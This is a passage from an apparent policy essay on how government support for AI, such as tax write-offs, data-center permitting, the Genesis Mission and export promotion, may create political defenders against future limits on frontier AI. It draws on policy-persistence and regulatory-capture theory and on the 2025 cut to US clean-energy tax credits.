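The balance between a policy's supporters and opponents can change. The political scientist Grace Skogstad found that farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all supported the European Union's early biofuel policy. Some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU reduced its support for biofuels but did not end it.

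### A subsidy that nobody would adopt today

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, argue that the usual explanation for a subsidy's survival, that its beneficiaries organize to defend it, is incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they would presumably be strong enough to win it even if nobody had adopted it before. A full explanation has to show how the earlier decision changed the later contest. In their model, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1999, the earlier decision changes the contest by leading a company to invest.

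As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company owns a building that it can run as a warehouse or a data center. Converting it costs $3 million in either direction. A warehouse earns $10 million a year. A data center earns $15 million with a subsidy and $4 million without one, and the subsidy costs the public $12 million a year. The company can offer the politician in charge a campaign contribution, and the politician will grant the subsidy in return for $1 in contributions for each $1 of its net cost to the country, counting the company's profits.

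| Millions of dollars, for the coming year | Building is a warehouse | Building is already a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit with the subsidy | 15 − 3 = 12 | 15 |
| Company's profit without it | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| **Most the company would pay for the subsidy** | **2** | **8** |
| Country's total with the subsidy | 12 − 12 = 0 | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Country's total without it | 10 | 7 |
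| **Contribution the politician requires** | **10** | **4** |
| Outcome | No subsidy | Subsidy |

If the building is still a warehouse, the company would pay at most $2 million to get the subsidy. Getting it would take $10 million in contributions, so the company doesn't try. Once it has converted the building, it would pay up to $8 million to keep the subsidy and needs to pay only $4 million. The amount it would pay has risen by $6 million, twice the conversion cost, because it has already spent the $3 million needed to benefit from the subsidy and would have to spend another $3 million to convert back if the subsidy ended.

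A subsidy in the first year makes the conversion worthwhile. With it, the company would earn $23 million over two years from a data center, after paying for the conversion and making a $4 million contribution in the second year. It would earn $20 million from a warehouse over the same period. Without the subsidy, converting would leave it with only $12 million.

Persistence can also deter governments from adopting useful policies. If the subsidy brought the public a one-time benefit of $15 million, one year of it would justify its $12 million cost. But voters who expect it to last two years would weigh the same $15 million benefit against a $24 million cost, and would prefer not to start it.

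The model depends on the company being the only lobbyist. An organized public could pay the politician to end the subsidy, and voters could elect someone who demands a higher price. If conversion were free, the first year's policy would have no effect on the second year's.

Dependence on a subsidy also gives the government leverage. The company with a data center would accept a safety rule that cost it $3 million a year if it believed officials would otherwise withdraw the subsidy.

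Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2002), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, argue that declining industries lobby harder for government support than growing ones, because newcomers to a growing industry compete away the gains. The cost of entering frontier AI protects established developers from some of that competition. If the industry's growth stalled, they might lobby harder.

### Benefits paid once and benefits that continue

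In July 2025 Congress passed a large tax law. Later that month the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for faster construction of data centers, more use of AI in government and more exports of American AI. Coate and Morris's model can be applied to each of these policies by asking whether a company that has already invested still needs the policy.

The tax law's investment write-off mostly does not create its own defenders. Companies in any industry can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. The total deduction is unchanged, but it comes sooner. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and would otherwise have deducted the cost in five equal yearly amounts. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% annual discount rate, the write-off is worth about $2.9 million. The largest buyers of AI equipment therefore gain billions of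 dollars, but their interest in defending the policy depends on what they plan to buy next, because servers they have already written off give them no reason to defend it.

The write-off is a tax break, and Pierson notes that tax breaks escape the yearly scrutiny that spending programs receive, which helps keep them off the agenda. But they tend to lack an agency to defend them. The political scientist Jake Haselswerdt found that older US tax breaks were more likely to disappear than older spending programs, and suggested that this was partly because officials disliked tax breaks.

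Faster permitting also helps companies mainly before they build. An executive order in July 2025 directed agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers and make federal land available, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for them. The gains go mostly to a small number of developers, utilities and construction companies. A company with a finished data center no longer needs fast permits unless it wants to expand, and it may not mind if its rivals have to wait. A company that leases federal land depends on the government for longer. The effect on officials may also last longer. If their superiors judge them by how quickly they approve data centers, they have a reason to oppose any limit that adds a safety review.

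Government purchases continue for longer, though at first they bring in little money. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, presumably hoping to gain lasting customers. The government makes much of the investment itself, as its employees learn to use a product. Like business users, these employees might resist the withdrawal of a model but have little reason to oppose a pause.

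Export promotion bears most directly on an international agreement. Another order in July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to support sales abroad of packages of American chips, cloud services and AI models, with help from federal lenders. The gain is highly concentrated and lasts as long as the sales do. Officials responsible for increasing America's share of the world market would have reason to object to a treaty that slowed that growth. The United States government also has a financial reason to object, because it has owned shares in the chip maker Intel since August 2025.

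These programs probably do little to pay for the industry's political campaigns. Profits from a tax break or an export loan can fund lobbying, but the donors who gave Leading the Future $75 million were already rich. The resource effects on officials may matter more, because the programs give them new duties and offices.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission comes closest to the classic pattern of a program that builds its own constituency. Led by the Energy Department, it aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The White House announced it in November 2025, and by December the department had awarded $320 million, largely to projects at its national laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

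The next round of funding spread the benefits widely. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), the Department of Energy advertised that applications had come from all 50 states. The 278 projects it selected in July 2026 involved 342 institutions, including 16 national laboratories, according to ANI's *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026). Many members of Congress therefore have a local recipient to protect.

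Companies also take part in the program. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams needed an industry partner to apply for this $293 million round. More companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits took part in the selected projects. But the program's money matters little to the largest companies, because the two rounds of awards together come to less than a tenth of 1% of the capital spending that the five largest AI investors planned for 2026.

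Eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. That is nearly four times the combined value of the two rounds of awards, though credits may cost a company much less than their face value. The companies are giving more than they receive, but they may gain scientists who learn to rely on their products.

The Genesis Mission has also acquired defenders inside the government. The Energy Department created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in a late 2025 reorganization. *FYI science policy briefs* (McKenzie, 2025) lists it among the offices now under Darío Gil, the mission's director. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Gil has spent months asking Congress for more money. Social Security's administrators similarly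 defended their program in its early years.

Gil does not seem to think the mission is secure. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said it would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and passed a bipartisan law establishing the program. Most of the mission's money comes from the department's regular budget, and President Trump did not directly request funds for it in his 2027 budget, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

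This makes the mission vulnerable to crowding out, in which one program's growth leaves less money for others. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science while its overall research funding was due to fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil disputes reports that his office has diverted research money to the mission. But scientists who lose grants may blame the mission anyway, and they can organize through their universities and professional societies.

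Laboratories that depend on Genesis would fight to keep its budget. They have much less reason to oppose a limit on frontier AI, although a pause would keep them from getting better models.

### The race as something officials learn

The Action Plan's title presents AI as a national race, and Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the administration has described Genesis as part of a broader competition with China. This idea predates both policies, but they may still have an interpretive effect by giving officials a way to judge their own work. An official whose program exists to win a race will tend to count new data centers and exports as success and any delay as failure, and to see a limit as a setback even if it makes the technology safer.

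Pierson's test is whether the belief changes what officials do. Sales of advanced chips to China offer a partial answer, because a race with China seems to call for withholding the chips, while Nvidia wants to sell them. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which was much more powerful than the chips it could sell there before. Supporters of the sales argue that America wins by keeping China dependent on its technology. If the idea of a race can justify both selling the chips and banning them, it does not explain the decision very well.

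The goal of staying ahead may still narrow the choices officials consider. Those who disagree about chip sales can all accept that goal, and then none of them has a reason to propose a joint limit. This kind of interpretive effect would matter most for lock-in, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the programs themselves.

### Why few voters defend AI programs

A policy gains support from voters only if they notice a result and connect it to the government. The political scientist Douglas Arnold called these conditions visibility and traceability. Traceability requires voters to link the result to a policy and the policy to someone they can reward or punish. In 2020 President Trump insisted that his name appear on pandemic relief checks, which made both links obvious.

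AI programs don't send voters a check. A tax write-off makes a data center slightly cheaper, which may help a developer train a better model. A business may then use that model to offer a better service, which a voter may like. But even a voter who loves the service has no reason to thank Congress. Pierson expects a policy's political effects to weaken as this chain of causes gets longer.

Voters often fail to recognize government support even when it reaches them much more directly. In a 2008 survey, the political scientist Suzanne Mettler found that 60% of Americans who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social program. So did 44% of people who had received Social Security, which suggests that even people who get a monthly payment do not always see it as coming from a government program.

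The companies that benefit employ tax lawyers and lobbyists who can trace their gains exactly, and the officials who run the programs know where their budgets come from. AI industrial policy is therefore likely to gain support from businesses and agencies but not much from voters. The drawbacks can be easier to trace than the benefits. Someone who lives beside a new data center can see it, talk to neighbors about it and find out which local officials approved it.

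The public has also made few commitments that depend on AI subsidies. In Pierson's example, American housing and road policy after 1945 led millions of families to buy homes in suburbs they could reach only by car, whereas repealing the AI write-off would not force any household to move.

### Support for AI in China and the European Union

In China, officials probably matter more than voters or companies as defenders of AI policy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and local officials who want promotion have reason to meet it. But the central leadership can override the interests its policies create. In 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group, and the government then tightened control of the internet industry at great cost to investors. If China's leadership wants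 to limit AI, the resistance created by government support may therefore be less durable than in the United States.

In the European Union, national governments may become defenders of AI spending. In 2025, the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large data centers for training AI, and received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. Governments that win a gigafactory will want it to be used. The EU had already adopted its AI Act in 2024, so one government can both subsidize and regulate AI. But because the Act came before the gigafactory proposal, this example can't show whether subsidies make later limits harder to adopt.

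### How much of the investment depended on policy

Most of the American buildout would probably have happened without these programs. In early 2025, before the tax law and the Action Plan, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $320 billion that year. They spent about $410 billion. Even if the new policies caused the whole increase, they would account for less than a quarter of the spending. The comparison is rough, because the companies may have expected the tax change when they made their plans. But a write-off worth about 3% of the price of a server is unlikely to decide whether a company builds a data center. Permits may matter more where a company cannot otherwise get power.

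This weakens the case that policy created the industry's resistance to limits. The company in Coate and Morris's paper came to depend on a subsidy because the subsidy had changed how it invested. A company that would have built its data centers without a tax break will still defend a tax break worth billions. But it fears a pause because of the data centers, so repealing the tax break would not remove that fear.

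The value of government support to a company limits what the government can demand in return. A company might accept a reporting duty to keep a 3% discount on its servers, but it would give up the discount rather than accept a pause in AI development.

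## A test case: the US clean-energy subsidies cut in 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's climate law, is the closest recent test of the idea that investment creates political defenders. By the time Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2024, companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of clean-energy projects, most of them in districts that Republicans represented. Those Republicans still voted to cut the subsidies in July 2025.

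### Subsidies designed to win defenders

Earlier climate bills in Congress had tried to make pollution more expensive. The Inflation Reduction Act instead made clean energy cheaper, mainly through tax credits, which reduce the tax a company or household owes. The Congressional Budget Office first put the law's climate spending at $369 billion over ten years. But the tax credits had no cap, and Goldman Sachs later estimated that the total could reach $1.2 trillion.

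The energy researcher Jesse Jenkins (2023), in *The political strategy, climate impact, and contingent success*, expected the subsidies to enlarge the clean-energy industries, which would then help defend the law against cuts. He also expected new jobs to give places that depended on fossil fuels a stake in clean energy. The law paid companies extra to build there. In many such places, a developer could claim 40% of the cost of a wind or solar farm instead of the usual 30%.

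Democrats passed the law without any Republican votes, so its designers wanted Republicans to have a reason to keep it. Bharat Ramamurti, one of Biden's economic advisers, said they had tried to create the largest possible constituency by steering investment toward Republican areas. Biden predicted in December 2024 that undoing these investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound", as Olorunnipa reports in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*.

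In an Oxford University policy brief, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) scored House Republicans on the clean-energy investment announced in their districts, how competitive their seats were and how often they had voted for environmental protection. They identified 32 who might oppose a large-scale repeal, 14 of whom had already signed a letter defending the credits. Republicans had a majority of about three seats, so even a few of the 32 could have blocked a bill. Mihan and Fankhauser thought a large-scale repeal would be difficult, though they warned that party leaders might still pressure the signers into voting for it.

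### How the defenders voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chairman of the House's tax committee in support of the clean-energy tax credits. The cuts became part of a much larger bill that also extended President Trump's tax cuts. Fourteen of the 21 repeated their support for the credits a week before the House voted on the bill in May. It passed by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that 13 House Republicans who had voted for the bill then asked the Senate to soften the cuts.

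The Senate passed its own version by 51 votes to 50, and the House accepted it on July 3 by 218 to 214. All 21 signers of the March letter voted yes, as The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* points out. The bill would have failed if two of them had voted no, because a tied vote fails in the House.

Of the 32 possible defenders on the Oxford list, only Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania voted no. He was on the list because of his environmental voting record, as Mihan and Fankhauser had found no eligible investment in his district.

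The subsidies' defenders failed even though most of the announced investment was in Republican districts. Mihan and Fankhauser counted $327 billion there, more than three-quarters of the total. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the Republican share at 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs.

### What Congress cut and what survived

The credits for buying electric cars ended on September 30, 2025, instead of in 2032. The credit for home solar panels ended that December, nine years early, according to *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025). Wind and solar farms can still qualify if construction began before July 5, 2026, or if they start operating before 2028 (EY, 2025). Congress also canceled most of the law's grant and loan programs, according to *Glass Half Full* (Bermel,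 2026).

Some credits survived. Mondaq's *Senate Passes Bill to Scale Back Clean Energy Tax Credits* shows that those for nuclear power and carbon capture kept their original end dates. Geothermal and battery projects kept their credits for several more years. But Congress barred companies with certain ties to China and other adversaries from claiming these credits.

Defenders of the original strategy can argue that the coalition saved part of the law. In May 2025, 38 House Republicans called for full repeal but did not get it. Some Republicans worked privately to soften the bill, and hours before the Senate voted, senators dropped a proposed tax on some wind and solar projects. However, the chairman of the House's tax committee called the Senate's energy text "virtually the House bill", according to E&E News' *What's next for IRA tax credits?*. Many Republicans also already liked nuclear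 power, so the nuclear credit might have survived without new defenders. Batteries are better evidence for the coalition, because much of that industry grew with the law's support. The coalition seems to have won wind and solar developers more time, but it did not save their credits.

Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* reports that investment rose 5% in 2025, to $278 billion, but that in the third quarter of 2026 it was $59 billion, 22% less than in the same quarter of 2025. The quarterly comparison may exaggerate the decline, because the totals include car purchases and buyers had good reason to hurry before the credits ended in September 2025.

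Factories suffered more. Companies canceled a record $8 billion of manufacturing projects in the last quarter of 2025, and manufacturing investment in early 2026 was 34% lower than a year before. Investment was still three times its level before Biden took office, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How OBBBA Reshaped U.S. Clean Tech Manufacturing, in Charts*. Each canceled factory leaves one fewer company to lobby for restoring the credits, so the feedback that was supposed to protect the law may now help prevent its return.

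### What voters near the projects noticed

The new projects did not win the Democrats many votes. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in vote share in counties that received investment with the change in similar counties that did not. It found no consistent reward or punishment for the Democrats across the 2024 presidential, congressional and gubernatorial elections.

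Surveys suggest one reason. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) surveyed 5,026 US adults in 2024 and calculated how far each lived from new projects. The nearest fifth of respondents were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than those farthest away in the same state, but no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible for the investments. The data rule out an effect larger than about 7 points, but not a small one. Nationally, 49% held their governor responsible and 41% held Biden responsible.

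Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on the projects more often than the White House did, and companies thanked governors and local officials more often than they thanked Biden. Voters who read the local news therefore had little reason to connect a factory with a federal law.

People may still come to like a policy without crediting the president who signed it. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared areas that qualified for the larger credits with others that also depended on fossil fuels but did not qualify. Support for state rules requiring a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 points more in the areas with larger credits. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points. The investment seems to have changed the opinions of some of the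 voters its designers most wanted to reach, but this did not change how their representatives voted.

### Four explanations for the failure

Gazmararian and colleagues found that Biden got no extra credit even near factories that were already operating. This weakens the argument that the law had too little time, although it was less than three years old when Congress cut it and many projects had not broken ground. Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, in the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, also doubt that passing the law earlier would have helped. They studied two Ford-backed battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky and found that both states had spent decades trying to attract car makers to the sites. Ford and its partner had announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law existed.

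Weak attribution explains why few voters defended the law, but not why the 21 Republicans voted as they did, since they had written a letter about the money and knew where it came from.

Partisanship explains their votes better. Ramamurti said he had probably underestimated how readily lawmakers would put ideology ahead of their constituents and local businesses. Republicans from safe seats had more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. When Senator Thom Tillis criticized the bill, Trump attacked him, and Tillis soon announced his retirement. Nordhaus notes in *After the Green Vortex* that two other Biden-era laws, on semiconductors and infrastructure, survived largely intact. Both had passed with Republican votes. This supports the partisan explanation but does not prove it, since Republicans may also have considered semiconductors more important to national security.

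The size of the bill made it harder for Republicans to break with their party. Don Bacon of Nebraska, one of the 21, said he had to weigh the bill as a whole and wanted its income tax rates. Local interests had more influence in 2023, when the House voted separately on a resolution to allow new tariffs on solar panels. It passed by 221 to 201, and would have failed if the 12 Democrats who voted against Biden's position had voted with him. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* finds that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to support the tariffs. It found no comparable effect for solar developers, who wanted cheap imports. But because the tariffs divided the solar industry, Democrats could more easily vote against Biden without seeming to oppose clean energy.

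The law's beneficiaries also did little to defend it. Many of the battery plants' future workers had not yet moved to the towns, while residents who disliked the plants already voted there. In Marshall, Michigan, three candidates who campaigned against the battery plant won seats on the township board in August 2024. Leaders of the construction and electrical unions understood what the federal law had done for their members, but local officials who had worked to attract the plants thought the money was already secure. In Coate and Morris's model, a company that has invested fights to keep its subsidy, but these officials believed the plants no longer needed one. In December 2025 Ford announced large layoffs in Kentucky.

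Partisanship probably decided the final vote, while weak attribution and mobilization made it safer for Republicans to follow their party. Lack of time is the explanation with the least evidence.

### How AI's defenders differ

AI companies could probably defend themselves better than the clean-energy industry did, although they have some weaknesses of their own.

| Feature | Clean energy in 2025 | Frontier AI in 2026 | AI's defenders are |
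|---|---|---|---|
| Source of finance | Tax credits often worth 30% or more of a project's cost | Mostly company earnings and borrowing | Stronger against subsidy cuts, weaker if lenders pull back |
| Ownership | Many companies and rival technologies | A few very large companies | Stronger |
| Speed | Many projects not yet begun | Very fast spending, with many data centers already running | Stronger |
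| Link to one party | A law that only Democrats voted for | Allies and critics in both parties | Stronger, for now |
| Visibility of costs | Mostly in the federal budget | Near data centers, and in fears about jobs | Weaker |
| National security | Reliance on Chinese parts counted against it | Rivalry with China mostly counts in its favor | Stronger |

Finance matters because Congress could shrink the clean-energy industry by withdrawing its tax credits. Withdrawing the tax write-off for investment would not do the same to AI, since it is worth only about 3% of the price of a server. The law that cut the clean-energy credits also extended that write-off, which is not any party's signature policy.

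The few companies that dominate AI investment can organize more easily than hundreds of clean-energy firms, and they are spending faster. Four of them spent about $410 billion worldwide in 2025, compared with $278 billion of clean investment in the United States. The political influence of concentrated wealth has limits, however. Elon Musk, the world's richest man, denounced the 2025 bill and threatened to back primary challengers against Republicans who supported it, but the Senate passed it within hours of the threat.

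AI companies offer fewer local jobs. Ford and its partner expected to employ 5,000 people at the Kentucky plant, far more than work at a typical finished data center. If jobs on that scale did not make local representatives defend the clean-energy credits, data centers are unlikely to win much more support on a party-line vote. Neighbors can also easily see the drawbacks of data centers.

The AI industry's ties to the parties could also change. AI money supported both Republicans and Democrats in the 2026 midterms, and some Democrats may defend the industry. But the Trump administration has promoted AI as its own cause, as Biden did with clean energy. If Democrats come to see data-center tax breaks as Trump's policy, even those whose districts benefit may find the breaks easy to repeal once the party has the votes.

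National security concerns helped weaken the battery plants' position. Republican legislators from Michigan and Kentucky attacked electric cars because China dominates the supply chain. AI companies can use the same rivalry with China to argue against limits on their industry. But the rivalry could also justify imposing conditions on AI companies, much as Congress kept some clean-energy credits but denied them to companies with ties to China.

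The rules of Congress probably give AI's defenders their largest advantage. Republicans cut the credits through budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A rule on AI safety would normally need 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so 41 could block it. The clean-energy case is therefore a better guide to whether Congress could repeal a tax break for data centers than to whether it could adopt a pause. Cutting the credits also helped pay for tax cuts, which gave Republicans something to offer their voters. A pause would raise no money and might reduce tax revenue.

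## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from ordinary influence

The House version of the bill that cut the clean-energy credits in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, and critics called it regulatory capture. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. Effective lobbying increases resistance to limits on the industry. Capture also makes the government less able to impose those limits, because the agency responsible for imposing them now serves the companies.

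*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that groups that had failed to get their way were more likely to call the process captured.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He described a market in which industries demand favors and politicians supply them.

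If the government gives an industry money, newcomers will arrive to share it, so the industry may prefer rules that keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes or fix prices. According to Stigler, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with new refiners.

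Politicians supply these favors because parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, which is the collective action problem Olson described.

Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railroads carried freight farther and so faced less competition. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could replace the train. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave much weaker results.

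The closest AI equivalent is a license to build the most capable models. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed one to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and critics suspected he wanted to keep out smaller rivals. Congress did not adopt the idea, so the episode is evidence only of what OpenAI asked for.

### Why politicians hold something back

The economist Sam Peltzman amended Stigler's theory in 1976. In his version, politicians want support from consumers as well as producers, so the industry seldom gets everything it asks for.

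Suppose a politician sets the price of a product that costs $10 to make. Buyers would take 30 units if the product were free, and they take one fewer for each dollar of the price. Their gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. Because the producers are organized, the politician gives a dollar of profit three times as much weight as a dollar of buyers' gain.

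| Price | Industry's profit | Buyers' gain | Politician's support (3 × profit + buyers' gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $200 | 200 |
| $14 | $64 | $128 | 320 |
| $16 | $84 | $98 | 350 |
| **$18** | **$96** | **$72** | **360** |
| $20 | $100 | $50 | 350 |

The industry would choose a price of $20. A cut to $18 costs it $4 and gives buyers $22, so the politician makes the cut even though producers count for three times as much. A further cut to $16 would cost the industry another $12 and give buyers another $26, which is less than three times the industry's loss, so the politician stops at $18.

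The result does not depend on these numbers. Let support *M* fall as the price *p* rises and grow with profit *π*. The politician's best price satisfies

*M_π* × *π′(p)* = −*M_p*.

The right side is positive because a higher price loses support, so *π′(p)* must be positive too. This means the industry could still earn more at a higher price, so capture in this model is partial.

Peltzman also expected regulators to lean toward producers in a slump and toward consumers in a boom. If he was right, a fall in AI investment could make politicians more lenient toward the industry even as it has less money to spend on influencing them.

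### What a claim of capture has to prove

Stigler advised researchers to work out a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that shortcut. Almost every rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They ask for proof of three things:

1. A statement of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong.
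2. A shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Much of the famous evidence of capture falls short of this standard. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, not evidence of what the commission later did.

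They also treat capture as a matter of degree. If lobbying cuts a safety rule's value to the public from $100 million a year to $60 million, the capture is weak and the rule is still worth having. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture.

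Stigler worried about industries getting rules added to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss describe the reverse, "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules removed, weakened or left unenforced. One method is preemption, in which the federal government overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies, because repealing rules may fix the kind Stigler described but would give companies what they seek through corrosive capture.

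### Airlines and truckers lose their protection

For decades American airlines looked like a textbook case of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and entry, had not let a new major airline start since 1938. By the 1970s it even regulated coach seat sizes and the amount of meat in a sandwich, so that airlines could not compete on comfort. Yet Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980.

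Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) examines how a diffuse public interest beat companies and unions that wanted to keep the old rules, and gives much of the credit to ideas. Economists had criticized the rules for years, politicians took up the cause, and the regulatory commissions began loosening the rules before Congress told them to. According to a book review on the history site Bunk, the Teamsters union and the large trucking firms fought deregulation hard but lost to an alliance that ranged from the liberal senator Ted Kennedy to a self-described "radical conservative" who led the independent truckers.

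McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, thinks economic interests mattered too. By the early 1970s, regulation no longer benefited the airlines financially. Airlines that flew between states earned less than manufacturers, while unregulated airlines that flew within a single state charged lower fares and made higher profits. The industry was also divided. *Deregulating Transportation* (*Regulation*, 1978) reports that the specialist air freight companies supported free entry into their business and that the big airlines opposed it only mildly. Carpenter and Moss doubt that anyone has proved the airlines caused the board's behavior.

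The case is still evidence against any theory that a well-organized industry always keeps what it has. It is a less direct guide to AI, because Congress only had to remove a protection, not design a new restriction. Deregulation also promised voters cheaper tickets at a time of high inflation, whereas the main benefit of a limit on frontier AI would be preventing harm.

### An early map of influence on AI policy

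Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts named each channel of industry influence as important.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
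|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture: sponsored content, shared events, ties to journalists | 7 |
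| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. Their main fear was corrosive capture, which would leave weak rules or none. Companies using rules against competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

The counts measure what a small, non-random group of experts had noticed, not how far any channel moved policy, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard they are evidence of access. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes even the first test hard to apply. One expert might see capture in a policy that sacrifices privacy to innovation, while another might find the same policy sensible.

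Donations ranked low on this list, but two years later the AI networks spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms. Most participants in the Senate hearings Leach studied came from the technology industry, which supports the high ranking of agenda-setting. On academic influence, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of that article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that it did not disclose. Those ties don't make the argument wrong, and nobody has shown that the article changed a law. Companies' technical knowledge may give them more influence than any of these channels, but that influence is harder to trace.

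### The attempts to override state AI laws

The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws is a better test, because it would have changed policy directly. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in the budget reconciliation bill. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. So did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version, but she soon withdrew her support. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which overstates the opposition because Cruz voted with the majority once the ban was sure to lose.

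One workable test of the public interest is that people should not lose a state's protection until a federal rule replaces it. The ban fails this test because it offered no replacement. Its supporters would choose a different standard, arguing that one national market needs one set of rules and that small developers can't keep up with fifty. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for having no law at all.

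In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and other large companies lobbied Congress for a ban on such rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. It never became law, so policy did not shift, and the lobbying was at most a failed attempt at capture.

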